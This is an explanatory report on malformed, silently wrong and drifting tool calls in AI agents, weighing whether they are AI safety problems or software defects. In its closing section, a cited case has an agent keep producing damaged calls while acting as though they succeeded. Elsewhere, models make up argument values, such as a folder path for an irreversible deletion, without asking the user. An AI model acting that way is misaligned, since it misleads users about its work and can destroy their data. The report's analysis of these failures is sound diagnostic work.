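# Structured output failures in AI agents: a safety problem or a software defect?

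## What structured outputs and tool calls are

A structured output is text from a language model that must follow a fixed format so that a program can read it. If a shop's software expects a price as a number and the model writes "about twenty dollars", a person can still understand the price, but the software stops. Such mistakes matter more now that developers use language models as AI agents, which work through tasks in several steps with the help of other software. An agent searches files, sends messages or books travel by writing short structured requests that a program carries out, so a mistake in the text can delete a file or pay the wrong person.

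### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text from a fixed vocabulary: often a word or part of one, sometimes a single bracket or quotation mark. From all the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

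T is the temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. A program called the sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The procedure is the same for curly brackets as for ordinary words. A model writes well-formed data because training has made the right tokens likely at each point, but the sampler can still draw a wrong one. If every token of a 300-token output carried an independent 0.01% chance of breaking the format, about 3% of outputs would be broken.

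### JSON and schemas

Most structured outputs use JSON, a text format for data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines a JSON text as one that holds strings, numbers, the literals true, false and null, lists, and "objects", which are sets of named values inside curly brackets. A program that reads such text is a parser, and text that follows the rules "parses". Inside a string, a backslash begins an escape sequence, so `\n` stands for a new line, `\t` for a tab, and `\\` for an actual backslash. Parsers must accept all valid JSON but may accept other text too, so one program can read output that another rejects. Two programs can also get different data from the same output. When an object contains the same name twice, Bray notes, many parsers keep only the last value, while others report an error or keep both.

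A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values an output may contain. Take an agent that tidies up a programmer's Windows computer and has a tool for deleting folders. The tool accepts a path and a flag, "recursive", which decides whether everything inside the folder goes too. Its schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {"type": "string"},
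    "recursive": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["path", "recursive"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

JSON Schema's *object* reference page explains that, by default, every field is optional and extra fields are valid. Without the last two lines, an empty object would pass, and so would a call with ten made-up fields.

A program called a validator compares an output with the schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the body that maintains internet standards, calls an input that the validator rejects a "violation of the schema". It also says that validation rules may depend only on the schema and the input. A validator can therefore confirm that the path is a string, but not that it leads to the folder the user wanted to delete.

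### Tool calls, harnesses and the agent loop

A tool call is a structured output that names a function for software to run and the arguments to run it with. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes five steps. An application sends the model a request and a list of tools it may use, the model returns a tool call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends back the result, and the model answers or makes more calls. The tool descriptions go into the model's prompt in a syntax OpenAI has trained it on, and the model calls a tool by writing text.

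Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." A program called the harness parses the model's tool calls, usually validates them, executes them and returns the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, describes the harness as the part that provides the agent loop and execution logic.

An agent runs in a loop in which the model makes a tool call, receives the result and makes the next call, until it stops making tool calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this loop to ReAct, a 2023 design that alternated written reasoning with actions and observations. Each result joins the text from which the model predicts its next tokens, so a misleading result can affect every later step.

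Suppose the user asks the agent to delete `C:\work\old builds`, which holds obsolete versions of a program. The current versions sit next to it in `C:\work\builds`. A correct call carries these arguments, with the backslashes doubled as JSON requires:

```json
{"path": "C:\\work\\old builds", "recursive": true}
```

### Four faulty calls

The model may forget to double the backslashes:

```json
{"path": "C:\work\old builds", "recursive": true}
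```

JSON has no escape sequence `\w` or `\o`, so a strict parser rejects this text. Catching the error is partly luck, because if the folder had been `C:\temp\new`, the text would have parsed despite the same mistake. `\t` and `\n` are legal escape sequences, so the tool would have received a path containing a tab and a line break.

Or the model may add a field that the tool does not have:

```json
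{"path": "C:\\work\\old builds", "recursive": true, "dry_run": true}
```

In a dry run, a program lists what it would delete without deleting anything. Many real tools offer this option, but this one does not, so the call parses but breaks the schema, which is called a schema violation. Such calls occur in practice. The blog post *Better Models* describes how Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, called the file-editing tool of a harness named Pi with invented fields such as `requireUnique` and `matchCase`. In the rejected calls that its author inspected, the edit itself was correct byte for byte. In this report, a malformed call is one that either fails to parse or violates the schema.

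A well-formed call can be worse:

```json
{"path": "C:\\work\\builds", "recursive": true}
```

This parses, fits the schema and names the wrong folder. The current builds disappear.

In the last case, the model emits the correct call, but the harness pastes the path into a command line without quotation marks. The shell treats the space in "old builds" as a separator and passes on two paths, `C:\work\old` and `builds`. If the command runs from inside `C:\work`, the second path is the folder of current builds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, list this kind of splitting as one of four ways software changes a call before it runs. In their sample of 47,828 real shell calls, the command tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, changed 12.0% of those that carried code, escape sequences or long text.

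| Faulty call | Parses? | Fits the schema? | Where the fault arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single backslashes | No | Not reached | Model |
| Invented `dry_run` field | Yes | No | Model |
| Wrong folder | Yes | Yes | Model |
| Path split at the space | Yes, as emitted | Yes, as emitted | Harness or shell |

ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise, sorts tool-use errors differently, into seven types. Wrong argument names, wrong argument types, made-up function names and invalid formatting all produce malformed calls. A wrong argument value is the error in the wrong-folder case. The other two types, too few calls and needlessly repeated calls, show up only across a sequence of calls. ToolScan has no type for the split path because it classifies model errors, and in that case the model made none.

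Format drift is a gradual or context-dependent departure from the required format, within a session or between model versions. For example, the cleanup agent might start writing `folder_path` instead of `path` after forty calls. In *Better Models*, fresh requests never triggered the invented fields, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when the author continued one user's long session. *ContextEcho* (2026) also found that long coding histories can make models worse at following a format, though this mostly affected older models, and newer ones often scored near perfect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tested for drift between versions by giving several Claude releases the same prompts. It found, among other changes, that Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in an extra layer of metadata. The test was small and done by hand, so it shows that such changes happen but not how often.

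### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud if it produces an error visible to the harness or the model, and silent if a wrong output or action goes through with no error. The call with single backslashes fails loudly if the parser is strict, and the agent can recover. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a harness can return a message such as "Missing required 'location' parameter" with an error flag, and Claude will retry two or three times before apologising to the user. The wrong-folder call fails silently because the tool correctly reports that it deleted the folder.

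The harness determines whether a schema violation produces a visible error. Pi rejects a call with invented fields and requests another. Claude Code, according to *Better Models*, silently drops fields it does not recognise. Dropping `requireUnique` is harmless or even helpful, but dropping `dry_run` would turn a trial run into a real deletion. *Springdrift* (2026), which presents a software system for running agents, warns that code written to repair malformed JSON also hides gradual changes in field names and nesting. It gives this warning to explain a design choice and provides no measurements.

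The services behind the tools can be just as tolerant. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for senior staff. `vp` returned 28,417 records and `vice_president` returned none, both with a success code. The published schema required only a string, so both values were valid. Of 721,320 parameters in public interface descriptions, 15.2% declared any machine-checkable constraint. The researchers also sent deliberately faulty values to live services. All 111 faulty values returned an explicit error when the schema specified the constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the prose description mentioned it. Every request passed through the gateway of Monid, a company that employs several of the authors. The gateway validates requests before any vendor receives them, so the contrast measures the effect of a checkable constraint more than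 how careful the vendors are.

Agents notice tool failures much more often when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one tool fault partway through. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Kraishan altered tool results, not calls, and none of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. But an agent that has made a wrong call is in much the same position, with a normal-looking result and no error to prompt a second look.

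Stronger models have this problem too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested three models of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family on counting tasks in which a service silently misapplied a filter. The models gave a wrong count in 70.2% of runs. Finding the fault took extra queries because the response alone did not reveal it. The set-up is plausible, since Dip and colleagues found at least one such fault in 11 of the 15 public research services they probed.

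### Asking, checking and enforcing

Developers have three ways to get the format they want. They can describe the schema in the prompt and rely on the model's training, which OpenAI labels "best effort". They can check the output afterwards and reject or repair what fails. Or they can use constrained decoding, which enforces the format during generation by preventing the sampler from choosing any token that would break it. Providers offer constrained decoding for tool calls as strict mode. Without it, Claude may fill a passenger-count field with the word "two" instead of the numeral, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. With strict mode on, the invented fields in Pi's editing tool no longer appeared in the test runs in *Better Models*.

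Checking reports an error when a call is malformed, and enforcement prevents malformed calls. Neither helps when the model names the wrong folder, which satisfies any schema that allows a free choice of path, or when the shell splits the path after every check has passed. Enforcement can also make the `dry_run` call more dangerous. Strict mode prevents the model from writing that field, so it may well write only the other two, which leaves a valid order to delete the folder for real. A strict validator would have returned an error and left the folder in place.

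Putting quotation marks around a path prevents it from being split, and this fix requires no theory of AI. The fix for the wrong folder is less obvious, and it is unclear whether a missing rehearsal flag is a formatting problem at all. The question is which of these failures, if any, need the methods and attention of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and which are ordinary defects in software that uses a language model's output.

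## What separates a safety problem from a software defect

A software defect is a fault that makes a program do something other than what its developers or users require. A safety problem is a way a system can cause harm that people are unwilling to accept. One event can be both, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder, failing at its task and destroying somebody's work. Safety engineering, the older discipline that deals with aircraft and chemical plants, may be enough to handle even an event like this, without AI safety.

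### What depends on the label

Suppose the cleanup agent has deleted the current builds. If the company that runs it files this as a software defect, the programmers who maintain the harness are responsible for the fix. They might restrict the tool to certain folders and add a test that repeats the case before every release, and they would record the incident only in their bug tracker. If the company treats it as an AI safety problem, the model's developer would also measure, before releasing a model, how often it picks the wrong target for an irreversible action, and might train it to ask first. Someone would also report the deletion where other developers can learn from it. The label matters most while the cause is still unknown, and harnesses cause many of the failures that people blame on models.

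In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. They define AI safety broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on malformed tool calls qualifies if it has that aim. Because the definition classifies research by its aim rather than failures by their cause, two engineers could write the same validator, one to prevent deletions and the other to save money on retries, and only the first would be doing AI safety. The definition is therefore not enough to decide who should fix a given bug.

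For reporting, the best-known definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The blog beSpacific reproduces the full wording. An AI incident is an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
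- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD has separate terms for serious incidents and disasters. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the term "AI hazard" for events that could have caused harm but did not.

The deleted builds are an AI incident if files count as property. The same is true of the files deleted after the shell split a path at a space. The model had written a correct call in that case, but the definition includes harm caused indirectly by the use of an AI system. Such a broad definition suits an incident register, because people who report incidents often do not know what went wrong. It also means that an entry does not show whether the model, the harness or the shell needs fixing.

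### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers routinely confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson counts losses of equipment, money and information as well as deaths and injuries, so destroyed files can count as an accident.

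Her main example of a reliable but unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief false signals, which was normal. The software engineers understood from their instructions that these signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications. The instructions left out the noise, and nobody told the engineers to ignore the sensors while the craft was more than forty metres up. When a well-formed call names the wrong folder, the parser, the validator and the deletion tool likewise all meet their specifications.

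Another of Leveson's cases resembles a silent failure. An Air Force system had a relief valve, a backup valve and an indicator light. The light was meant to show the operator that the relief valve had opened, but it showed only whether power had reached the valve. When the valve once failed to open, the light still came on, the operator left the backup closed, and an explosion followed. A success code can similarly mislead an agent if it means only that a service accepted the request.

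An unreliable system can also be safe if it fails into a harmless state. An agent whose harness stops at every malformed call may finish few tasks but lose no files. Improving either reliability or safety can also worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but does more damage when it bursts because the pressure is higher. Strict mode carries a similar risk, as in the `dry_run` case.

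Leveson cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The hazardous ones arose most often because the written requirements did not match what the system needed, or because programmers misunderstood how their software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Leveson concludes that reducing coding errors does little for safety. That is too strong for agents, because the unquoted path is a coding error and correcting it removes one way to lose files. The finding about misunderstood connections applies better, because a tool's schema describes the connection between the model and a program.

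Leveson mostly looks for remedies in the design of the whole system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank backup components and protective devices among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. Extra devices can even cause accidents. In 1966, part of a Michigan reactor's core melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. For the cleanup agent, removing the hazard could mean providing a tool that moves folders to a recycle bin and cannot delete them permanently. This would protect the files whichever component made the mistake, without any change to the model. Leveson's argument is therefore a good reason to treat some well-formed calls as a safety problem, but a weaker reason to treat them as an AI safety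 problem.

### Harm from AI that does not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to assume that AI systems work, and so worry about the systems' values or misuse before asking whether they do work. From a public collection of more than 800 AI controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology.

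The taxonomy built from these cases has four groups: tasks that no system could perform, engineering failures, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or misleading claims about a product. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy. In Idaho, the team behind a formula for disability assistance had to discard two-thirds of its records because of data entry errors and other nonsensical entries, and built the formula from the rest. People then lost much of their support without warning. Both cases can be explained without a theory of machine goals.

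Raji and colleagues add a practical reason to put functionality first. People can disagree about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but the case against selling a product that does not work is much simpler, and tests can often settle it. Their sample consists of reported controversies, so it shows how AI products fail but not how often. They also dismiss fears of losing control of very capable AI as premature, because those fears depend on the system working. That does not follow from their cases, since an agent can get the name of a field wrong and still be capable enough to do serious damage, and it has become less convincing as models have improved.

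Some of the AI safety literature already covers malfunctions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists product functionality among the risks from malfunctions, but says AI products may be no different from other products in this respect. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes AI safety as the effort to make systems reliably avoid harmful outcomes when there is no attacker. That description covers a tool call that goes wrong by accident.

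However, Raji and colleagues mostly propose established remedies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product and against practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury. Medicine and transport have inspectors and accident investigators. If these institutions can deal with a faulty agent as they deal with a faulty car, AI safety researchers may have little to add, even though the harm is real.

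### The case for ordinary engineering

Programs received malformed input long before language models existed. Parsers and validators catch it, and exception handling (the code that runs when an operation fails) retries the operation, stops, or undoes the work. On one view, a malformed tool call is another bad input that programmers already know how to handle.

Several research groups now apply exception handling to agents. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of exception, including outputs that fail validation, tool calls that fail to run and malformed responses from other services. Its framework classifies an exception when it occurs and picks a ready-made response from a registry. The response can combine a local repair, a decision about whether to continue, and a return to an earlier state.

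The same paper contains a good argument against leaving everything to ordinary engineering. Zhou and colleagues consider the usual way of handling errors, the "try-catch" block, inadequate for agents. It runs recovery code when an operation fails, but an agent's error may have begun many steps earlier, in a bad plan. Their list of errors therefore includes conflicting goals and circular reasoning as well as failed tool calls. A retry will not help an agent that has misunderstood its task, and a try-catch block will not detect the mistake if the resulting call is valid. The evidence for the framework itself is thin. It consists of a single case study, in which the framework recovered an agent called AutoPR from an error that had started in the agent's reasoning.

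The current international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), usually known by its number, 25010, lists safety as one of nine quality characteristics. Safety was not one of them in the 2011 edition. The standard divides safety into operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. *ISO 25010*, a reference page on the standard, defines "fail safe" as a product's ability to put itself into a safe mode, or return to a safe condition, when a failure occurs. "Safe integration" means that a product stays safe during and after its connection to other components, which a developer needs when attaching a model to a deletion tool. An engineer who files the lost builds under quality can therefore still treat them as a safety failure and describe them in the standard's terms.

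Machine learning fits this scheme less well. A companion standard, summarised in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, changes the definition of functional correctness for AI systems because they "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". One wrong result on valid input is a bug to fix in a conventional parser, but the standard treats some wrong results from a model as normal, so users of the model have to decide how many they can tolerate and what happens when one occurs.

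Some writers object to the term "AI safety". According to *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, an aeroplane can be unsafe because of how it was built, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and only its applications are safe or unsafe. Tool calls partly support this view because the same wrong file path is harmless in a chat window but destructive in a deletion tool. However, a model that often picks the wrong target brings that tendency into every application that uses it, and only its developer can correct it at the source.

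### Does a wide definition dilute AI safety?

If every parsing error counts as an AI safety problem, the term covers most of software testing and no longer directs attention to anything in particular. Similar objections were common before tool calls entered the discussion. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction: "Broadening definitions is usually foolish". Yudkowsky argues that different problems need different thinking, and he wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, would rather people named the specific danger they mean. Albergotti adds that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm does not also handle discrimination, retraining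 and carbon emissions, and that no single body could handle them all.

Researchers have deliberately broadened the term "AI safety" before. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a former research director at the UK government's AI safety institute recalls that researchers worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving cars that crash. Some later promoted the narrower phrase "existential safety" to undo the effect.

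Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti the opposite account, that AI safety was always broad and others have tried to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry about priorities by arguing that, under a wide definition, work on catastrophic risk loses only its automatic priority and will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. This is reasonable, but it assumes that funders and laboratories can compare such different projects on their merits. Malformed calls are easy to count and quick to fix, and a team that wants visible progress may choose to work on them for that reason.

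Most of these objections concern bias, fairness and content moderation, and they may not apply to an agent that destroys files. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a common definition in safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. It argues that discussions of AI have since expanded the concept to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and extinction, and to milder harms, but takes no position on whether this is progress. On this account, property damage from a malfunction was a safety concern before the concept expanded. The dilution objection is much stronger when an error only requires a retry, because risk in safety science depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

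### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between structured data and the program that read it, though no language model was involved.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and watches for attacks. One bad memory access there can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends it files of patterns to look for. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

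The missing value caused no failures for months because every pattern of this type, in the tests and in the first real updates, had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the value. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in that field. The company's validator checked the new file against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed along with Windows. In structured-output terms, the file satisfied a schema that described the program incorrectly.

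In *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), CrowdStrike apologises for a "widespread outage". About 99% of Windows sensors were back online ten days later. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines estimated its costs at $500 million.

This was a large accident by Leveson's definition, but it was not an AI safety matter. Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike states that the pattern files are separate from them. Engineers wrote the patterns, and the code ran as written. The repairs were also conventional. CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. New tests put a specific value in every field, and updates go out in stages so that a bad one reaches few machines.

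The case also shows that engineers can fail to prevent a defect they know how to prevent, so the phrase "ordinary defect" should not be reassuring. Checking the length of a list is among the oldest precautions in programming. A security company left it out, and the fault then went undetected through a stress test, a fixed set of 12 automated test cases and several real deployments.

### Four tests

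Since severity cannot separate the two classes, other properties of a failure have to. The arguments above suggest four questions:

1. Can the failure cause harm without a second fault?
2. Does it come from learned behaviour?
3. Does the fix alter the model's reasoning or its refusals?
4. Would ordinary software testing catch it?

Each yes to the first three questions, and a no to the fourth, makes a failure more of an AI safety problem. A yes to only the first question indicates a safety problem of the kind Leveson studies, which may have nothing to do with AI.

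The question about a second fault comes from comparing the two accidents. CrowdStrike's mismatch caused harm only because a length check was missing, while the Mars Polar Lander crashed although no component had failed. Applying the test consistently requires a definition of a fault, and Leveson's usage is the clearest. In her usage, a component has failed only if it does not meet its own requirements. A harness is therefore at fault if it skips a check it is required to perform, but not if its designers never planned a confirmation step that would have prevented the loss.

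Learned behaviour is what a model does because of its training, rather than because a programmer wrote code for it. This difference determines who can fix a problem. A programmer can find and change the line that omits a length check. A tendency learned from training data has no line of code to change, so someone has to retrain the model, give it different instructions or build something around it that limits the damage.

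The question about the fix matters because repairing one property can damage another, as with the stronger tank. Adding quotation marks around a path doesn't change the model. Other repairs change which tokens the model can write, which might affect how well it reasons or whether it can refuse a request, either in words or by withholding a tool call. If so, a programmer who only meant to fix a format has also changed the model's safety behaviour, perhaps without anyone testing the result.

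Ordinary software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The question is whether a competent set of tests would reveal the failure, even if the developer never ran them. A test with a specific value in field 21 would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault every time it ran. Failures that depend on sampling are harder to find. If each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a hundred test runs will all succeed about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). More runs solve that problem if the tester knows which situations to try and can recognise a wrong result that looks normal.

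## Why models produce malformed calls and drift from a format

In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes a model that calls tools without constrained decoding as following "a learned convention". The server joins the conversation and the tool descriptions into one text, with special markers between the parts. The model was trained on many texts in which a marker opens a tool call and a name and arguments follow, and it continues new texts the same way. It can depart from the convention at any token, for instance by answering in prose instead of calling a tool, or by mismatching brackets halfway through an argument.

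Some tool calls are harder for a model to write than others because of how the provider encodes them. Ronacher infers from leaked fragments that Anthropic's models write a simple text argument directly between two markers but write a list of objects as JSON, in which they must escape every line break and quotation mark. A dedicated format for tool calls doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in one Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard category whose tasks need several functions, models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in their function-calling modes, compared with 21 times when an ordinary prompt asked for the calls.

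### Omitted and malformed calls

ToolScan sorts errors into seven types by what is wrong with a model's output, such as a made-up function name or a needlessly repeated call. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) classifies errors by the stage at which a call goes wrong. A call can fail to start properly, carry wrong arguments, cause an error while the tool runs, or return a result that ruins a later step. The researchers gave 14 models 1,980 invoice-checking tasks, which required tools for reading invoices, querying a database and updating it.

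Failure to start a tool call properly was by far the most common error in the smaller models. Huang and colleagues defined this error as a call with a wrong tool name or an invalid structure, but when they read 200 randomly chosen failures from three small models, about 68% contained no call at all. One model stated the payment amount in a sentence instead of querying the database. The other 32% were malformed calls. Some named the tool `database_query` instead of `db_query_tool`, and others had broken syntax, missing fields or invented ones. An omitted call is harder to catch than a malformed one because the parser has nothing to reject, so the harness needs a way to detect that a call was due.

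Every model ran at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, so the small models' errors came from scoring the wrong token highest rather than from random sampling. Larger models did much better. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, success rose from 13.9% at 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 100% at 32 billion, though it slipped to 95.1% at 72 billion. GPT-4.1 also reached 100%. All of these are older models tested on one narrow task, so the split between omitted and malformed calls is a poor guide to how the strongest current models fail.

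### Arguments that the model makes up

A call can also start correctly and carry the wrong contents. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted failures in filling in arguments into five types:

- missing information: the model leaves out an argument that the task needs
- redundant information: it sets an option the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results
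- hallucinated name: it invents a field that the tool does not have
- task deviation: it gives a value that differs from what the user asked for
- specification mismatch: it gives a value of the wrong type, range or format

To trace the causes, the researchers took 600 runs from each of four models and altered the inputs in 15 ways, changing the tool's documentation, the user's request or the results of earlier tools. They then compared the new arguments with the original ones. False data types in the documentation produced specification mismatches in 20.5% to 24% of runs, while no other alteration produced them in more than 7.3%. The rate of invented field names stayed below 4% under every alteration, so the researchers conclude that this error comes mainly from the model itself.

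Removing a detail from the user's request produced the worst results. In 42% to 59% of runs, the models called the tool with a value that departed from the task, often one they had made up. Those figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The two OpenAI models in the test departed from the original values in about 20% of runs even after a trivial change, such as a different style of field name in an earlier result. The experiment also used single exchanges, so the models had little chance to ask the user anything.

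NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear user instructions that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise, tested that behaviour more directly. The models it tested also tended to make up plausible values instead of asking a question, which its creators attribute to training on next-token prediction. This explanation makes sense because, once a model has written a field's name and a colon, a plausible value is a much more likely continuation than a question to the user. A schema that requires the field makes a made-up value even more likely. If somebody tells the cleanup agent to "delete the old builds" without naming a folder, the agent's call will fail validation unless it includes a path, and a made-up path will pass.

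Some models fill in fields they could have left blank. Li and colleagues gave models a search tool with all twenty fields visible, for a task that needed three. Over 751 calls, the models filled in an average of 5.4 fields and as many as 17. Two models supplied a value they had no way of knowing in every call, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, a wildcard that wasn't in the schema. Since every model had the same tool, the habit must come from how developers trained each one.

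### Invented fields in newer models

Larger and newer models generally make fewer of these mistakes, which is why Ronacher's case from July 2026 attracted attention. Pi's editing tool takes a file path and a list called `edits`. Each entry in the list holds the text to replace and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field at the end of an entry:

```json
{"oldText": "...", "newText": "...", "requireUnique": true}
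```

The extra names varied from call to call. Ronacher collected more than a dozen, including `id`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. None of the older Anthropic models Ronacher tried added extra names with the same tool.

The failure was hard to reproduce: fresh requests never caused it, and neither did many longer sessions. To reproduce it, Ronacher needed another user's transcripts, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. The failure rate of about 20% comes from continuing that one session, so it is not a general rate for Opus 4.8. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and strict mode ended the failures. The errors did little harm because Pi rejected the faulty calls and asked for new ones. If attempts were independent, three in a row would fail less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), but retries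 that start from the same history are not really independent.

Unfamiliarity with a format cannot fully explain why models produce malformed calls. According to pi-mono's *Changelog* (2026), the `edits` list became the only way to pass replacements in Pi on 29 March 2026. Older models can hardly have seen much of it in training, but they still managed to use it.

Ronacher noticed that the invented fields appear just after the model finishes a replacement text, which is often several hundred tokens long and full of escape sequences. The model must then choose between a closing bracket and a comma. A single wrong comma is enough to cause the error, because valid JSON then requires another field and the model has to name it. Ronacher suspects that Claude Code's editing tool makes the comma more likely. That tool has flat fields for the old and new text and an optional flag, `replace_all`, so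 a model trained heavily on it may have learned that an edit can end with one more option. Pi's format has no such option, so the model makes up a different name each time.

### The forgiving-harness hypothesis

Ronacher's larger hypothesis is that Anthropic's training rewards sloppy calls. Ronacher read Claude Code's compressed source code and found that the harness drops unknown fields, accepts several names for the same field, and repairs broken Unicode escapes. If Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in such a harness, a call with a stray field completes the task and earns the same reward as a clean one, so training does almost nothing to discourage such errors. A model could get better at the tasks while losing the ability to follow someone else's schema exactly.

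The evidence for the failure is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Ronacher could reproduce the failure and switch it off, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot see how Anthropic trains its models. Tolerance also explains only why an error would survive training, not how it began, which is why the optional flag in Claude Code's tool matters to the argument. Ronacher also tested OpenAI's available Codex models, except GPT-5.6, and found no similar decline. Those models differ from Anthropic's in far more than the harness, so the comparison only weakly supports the explanation.

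A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and tools, using a harness that drops unknown fields for one copy and a harness that rejects such calls for the other. If the hypothesis is right, the copy from the tolerant harness should later invent more fields in unfamiliar tools. Researchers with an open model and enough computing power could do this without Anthropic's help. There are cheaper checks too:

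- Rename Pi's fields to match Claude Code's in the session that failed. If habit is the cause, the errors should become rarer.
- Record Claude Code's calls before the harness cleans them. If tolerance is the cause, they should contain stray fields as well.
- Make the replacement texts shorter. If the model loses its place after a long string, short edits should fail less often.

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) gives some support to the idea of habit. Its experiments changed the form of an agent's tools, for example by merging them, and scored the same runs in two ways. Strict scoring rejected calls that broke the new schema, while lenient scoring carried them out as the equivalent original, or "native", calls. With the tools fully merged, lenient scoring raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, by 69 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 15. Strict scoring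 rejected 66% of the calls that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, made with fully merged tools, typically because it used a native tool name instead of the merged tool. These models often chose a sensible action but expressed it in the wrong form. The experiments did not vary how tolerant the training harness was, so they do not test the main part of Ronacher's hypothesis.

### Errors that repeat within a session

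Ronacher's halved error rate shows that a session's history affects how often the model makes errors. That history includes the model's own earlier calls, so a faulty call becomes another example for the model to follow.

*Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, by a developer who writes as edhiblemeer, describes an extreme case. In Japanese sessions that ran for hours, the marker that opens a tool call turned into stray words such as "count" or "court". Claude Code no longer recognised the calls, and their arguments appeared as ordinary text in the chat. The model kept producing damaged calls and behaved as though they had worked. Rolling the session back to before the first damaged call solved the problem, as did replacing the history with a summary, but reloading the full history brought it back.

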